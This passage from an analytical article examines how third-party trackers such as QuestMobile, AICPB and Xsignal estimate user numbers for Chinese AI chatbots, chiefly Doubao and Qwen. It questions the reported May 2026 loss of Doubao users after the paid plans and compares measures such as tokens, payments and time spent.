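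Commentators have also drawn opposite conclusions from QuestMobile's estimate that Doubao has 345 million monthly users. In *别拿3.45亿当底气*, 王 (2026) complains that people kept citing the figure as proof that ByteDance was in a position to charge. 王 thinks those users are the main obstacle to charging, because they came through ByteDance's other apps, preinstalled copies on phones and recommendations from relatives, and never expected to pay.

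### Governments

Beijing Youth Daily's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026), a Beijing city government page dated 5 August 2026, puts Doubao at over 382 million monthly active users and more than 180 trillion tokens a day. The page credits the text to the newspaper but does not name a tracker.

The user figure almost certainly comes from QuestMobile, which had published the same number in its half-year list the day before, according to 凤凰网科技. The token figure comes from ByteDance. The page therefore combines an outside estimate of app users with a company's count of all use of its models, and a reader could easily take both for official statistics. The user figure would have been much higher if the newspaper had used Xsignal.

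The page promotes Beijing's AI industry, and ByteDance is based in Beijing. Hangzhou's government similarly promoted Alibaba when it published Qwen's holiday orders.

China also has an official survey of internet use, which the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) has run since 1997 and publishes twice a year. CNNIC's report on 2025, *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), covers generative AI. The survey can help check how many people use AI at all, but it comes out too rarely to show which app gained most over a nine-day holiday.

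Figures also go out of date as policy analysts repeat them. The Asia Society, an American think tank, wrote in an account of the holiday campaigns that Doubao had about 163 million monthly users, without naming a tracker in that sentence. QuestMobile had already counted an average of 179 million *weekly* users in the first weeks of 2026, and an app can't have more users in a week than in the month that contains it. The think tank's number was probably a few months old or from a tracker with lower estimates.

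### The companies and the trackers' interests

None of the three companies is known to have publicly disputed a tracker's figure for its chatbot. Tencent came closest when it announced a daily user total for Yuanbao that was higher than QuestMobile's estimate, but it wasn't responding to QuestMobile. 杜 and 罗 note that Tencent used its own definition of a user.

When AICPB reported in June that Doubao had lost users, ByteDance responded to rumours that it would deliberately make the free version worse, not to the reported loss. It denied the rumours, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Free, But Betrayed"... User Exodus Over Rumors Surrounding China's Top AI 'Dobao'*.

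The companies' media connections don't correspond neatly to particular trackers either. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which reported Doubao's loss of users with comments from AICPB's founder. A Chinese summary, 中财网's *第三方数据显示豆包推出付费计划后月活减少610万* (2026), mentions this ownership. But the newspaper had also reported Doubao's lead, using AICPB in 2024 and QuestMobile in 2025, and other outlets also reported the loss.

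The trackers sell data, so a headline that quotes them is free advertising. MoonFox reposted the Nikkei Asia article on its own site, above a link for business enquiries. A tracker may also sell to the companies it ranks, since app makers have an obvious use for data on their rivals. No source cited here documents a Chinese tracker changing an estimate to please a customer. The App Annie case shows that a tracker can mislead its customers about how it makes its estimates, but that happened in another market.

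News outlets have a stake in some rankings too. 杜 and 罗 report for the Beijing News, whose AI research institute compiles a monthly ranking with Xsignal. 36Kr has a similar arrangement with AICPB. These partnerships give readers free, regular data, but an outlet is unlikely to publish a critical test of a ranking it helps produce.

Some articles combine figures from several trackers without warning readers. 财讯网's *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), which appeared in a commercial news section, uses Xsignal for the size of the overseas market, AppMagic for revenue and AICPB for individual apps. It reports about 1.11 billion monthly chatbot users outside China and about 1 billion for ChatGPT alone. These two numbers come from different trackers and months, and may cover different countries, so dividing them to conclude that 90% of chatbot users use ChatGPT would be unreliable.

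### Did Doubao lose 6 million users in May?

On 4 May 2026, Doubao's page in Apple's App Store listed three paid plans, at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Plans Subscriptions for AI Chatbot Doubao* (2026). The basic version would stay free.

ByteDance confirmed a paid professional version of Doubao on 3 June and said that everyday functions such as search and image generation would remain free, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's AI App Doubao to Launch Paid Professional Version*. On the same day, AICPB published its estimate that Doubao had 330 million monthly users in May, down 1.81%, or about 6.07 million, from April, according to a Yicai article on 凤凰网科技. This was the app's first fall in monthly users since its rapid growth began.

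AICPB's founder, Li Bangzhu, called the fall a "worrying sign" and suggested that charging might be premature, according to 中财网. Headlines went further, including that of 中央社's *中國AI應用收錢難 豆包推出付費版流失600萬用戶* (2026) ("Doubao launches paid version, loses 6 million users"), although the article explains that ByteDance had not yet collected any money. *China* (2026), an 8 July article on a German investor site, states in its headline that ByteDance was losing users because of the subscription.

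QuestMobile's figures look very different. TMTPost, a Chinese technology site, reported its May totals on 17 June. The table sets them beside AICPB's, with AICPB's April figure for Doubao from KrASIA's *Doubao prepares paid subscriptions as ByteDance seeks AI returns*:

| Monthly users in 2026, millions | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, AICPB | not given | 336 | 330 | not given |
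| Doubao, QuestMobile | 345 | not given | 368 | 382 |
| Qwen, AICPB | not given | under 221* | 234 | not given |
| Qwen, QuestMobile | 166 | not given | 162 | 167 |

*\* Calculated from the rise of more than 13 million that 王 reports.*

QuestMobile's figures don't rule out a fall in May, because the April total is missing. Doubao could have gained 29 million users in April to reach 374 million, lost 6 million in May and then gained 14 million in June, but steady growth is the simpler explanation.

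Xsignal's data don't show whether Doubao's user numbers dipped by 2% in May. Xsignal put combined app and web users at around 500 million in each month from March to May, and rounding could hide a dip of that size. Its June figure was a record 528 million.

AICPB's May figure for Doubao is 10% below QuestMobile's, but that gap alone doesn't discredit the fall AICPB reported, because a constant bias would affect April and May equally. Chance might not explain the fall either. If AICPB drew a separate random sample of 200,000 phones each month, the usual margin of error for the change would be about 3 million users, half the reported loss. But AICPB's method isn't known, so its sources or model may have changed between the two months. A 2% shift in the mix of phones could produce the whole fall.

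AICPB's figures for Qwen are another reason for caution, because they aren't consistently lower or higher than QuestMobile's. In February AICPB's daily peak was less than half of QuestMobile's, but in May its monthly total was 44% higher. AICPB may count more countries or versions of Qwen in its monthly ranking.

Even if the fall was real, AICPB's totals don't show why people left. Asia Business Daily describes posts by people looking for free alternatives to Doubao, so some probably left over the plans. TMTPost mentions a poll of more than 90,000 people in which 43% said they wouldn't use Doubao if it charged, but many people who say that never act on it, particularly when the basic version stays free. 王 concedes that one month's change can't explain everything, but argues that just hearing about charges was enough to make people uninstall the app.

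Other writers combined the two series. The July article on 凤凰网科技 describes a loss of 6.1 million users in May, followed by a recovery to QuestMobile's 382 million in June. The loss figure comes from AICPB, and QuestMobile had reported no loss. If both figures belonged to one series, Doubao would have gained 52 million users in a month. A fair test of the recovery would use AICPB's own total for June.

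The paid plans started on 24 June, and a lasting effect on user numbers should have appeared after that. But QuestMobile's and Xsignal's totals for Doubao both rose over the summer. Some people may have left because of the charges, but more joined.

### Tokens, payments and time spent

The Yicai article about Doubao's loss also questioned how much user numbers matter. It compared AICPB's May estimates of monthly users, 988 million for ChatGPT and 36 million for Claude, with their makers' annualised revenue, about $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic. The contrast is exaggerated, since much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that use its models without opening the Claude app. During 2026, Chinese companies and journalists paid more attention to several other measures.

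ByteDance prefers to report tokens. Its models processed 120 trillion a day by March 2026, a thousand times as many as in May 2024, and 180 trillion by June. Token use rose by half in those three months, while QuestMobile's monthly total for Doubao rose 11%. Token counts are a reasonable guide to how much computing the models need, but they can't replace a count of people.

Token figures are also easy to misprint, because few readers know what number would be plausible. In their August article, 杜 and 罗 give ByteDance's daily total as 1.8 million tokens instead of 180 trillion, which is too low by a factor of 100 million.

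Some token counts cover only one channel. Nikkei Asia reports that Chinese models had over 35% of the global market in February, up from 10% a year earlier. Its data come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. OpenRouter can count use of its own service exactly, but it has no data on use inside the Doubao app, so its ranking doesn't show which chatbot the Chinese public uses.

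Alibaba has made revenue from tokens one of its main targets, according to 杜 and 罗. Token revenue is harder to inflate with giveaways than a user count, but it leaves out people who use a chatbot for free, as nearly all of Doubao's users still do.

The number of paid subscribers would show how many people value Doubao enough to pay for it, but by late July ByteDance had disclosed neither that number nor how much subscribers had paid. Sixth Tone reports that before the plans began, the app earned less than 1 million yuan a day, or under 365 million a year. Xsignal estimated that processing Doubao's tokens cost about 8 billion yuan a year. If both estimates are right, revenue covered less than 5% of that cost, and each additional free user increased the loss.

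Completed purchases are closer to what Alibaba wants from Qwen. Its affiliate Ant Group reported that AI Pay, a payment service for purchases made through AI, passed 100 million users during the holiday and 120 million transactions in February, according to China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026). That is about 1.2 transactions per user. A purchase is stronger evidence of use than opening an app, but Alibaba's vouchers paid for many of the holiday purchases. Purchase counts also leave out people who use a chatbot to write or study, and those uses make up most of what Doubao offers.

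Time spent and frequency of use show whether people do more than open an app once, but outsiders estimate both from the same kinds of panels they use for user numbers. Both are also easy to misread. In November the newspaper 每日经济新闻 posted QuestMobile's figures and stated in a hashtag that the average Doubao user asks it 2.4 questions a day. The number is evidently 72.0 uses a month divided by thirty, but a "use" is an opening of the app, and someone may ask ten questions in one session or none.

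王 treats Doubao's average of under 20 minutes a day as a weakness, because people spend 70 to 110 minutes a day with AI products made for voice chat. But a companion app succeeds by keeping people talking and an assistant doesn't need to, so time spent is more useful for tracking one app over several months than for comparing different kinds of product.

Media attention is a poor substitute for any of these estimates. In the ranking that the Beijing News compiles with Xsignal, Qwen overtook Doubao in April as the most discussed AI app, after Doubao had led for nine months. By June Doubao had dropped to third, even though Xsignal's count of Doubao users reached a record that month.

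Growth in users can become a problem when computing power is short. Kimi's monthly users rose 62% to 42 million in July after Moonshot released a new model, according to 杜 and 罗. On 19 July the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions so that it could serve its existing subscribers. ByteDance, which has far more users to pay for, is moving some staff from Doubao's shrinking chat team to work on making money from the app, TechNode reported in September.
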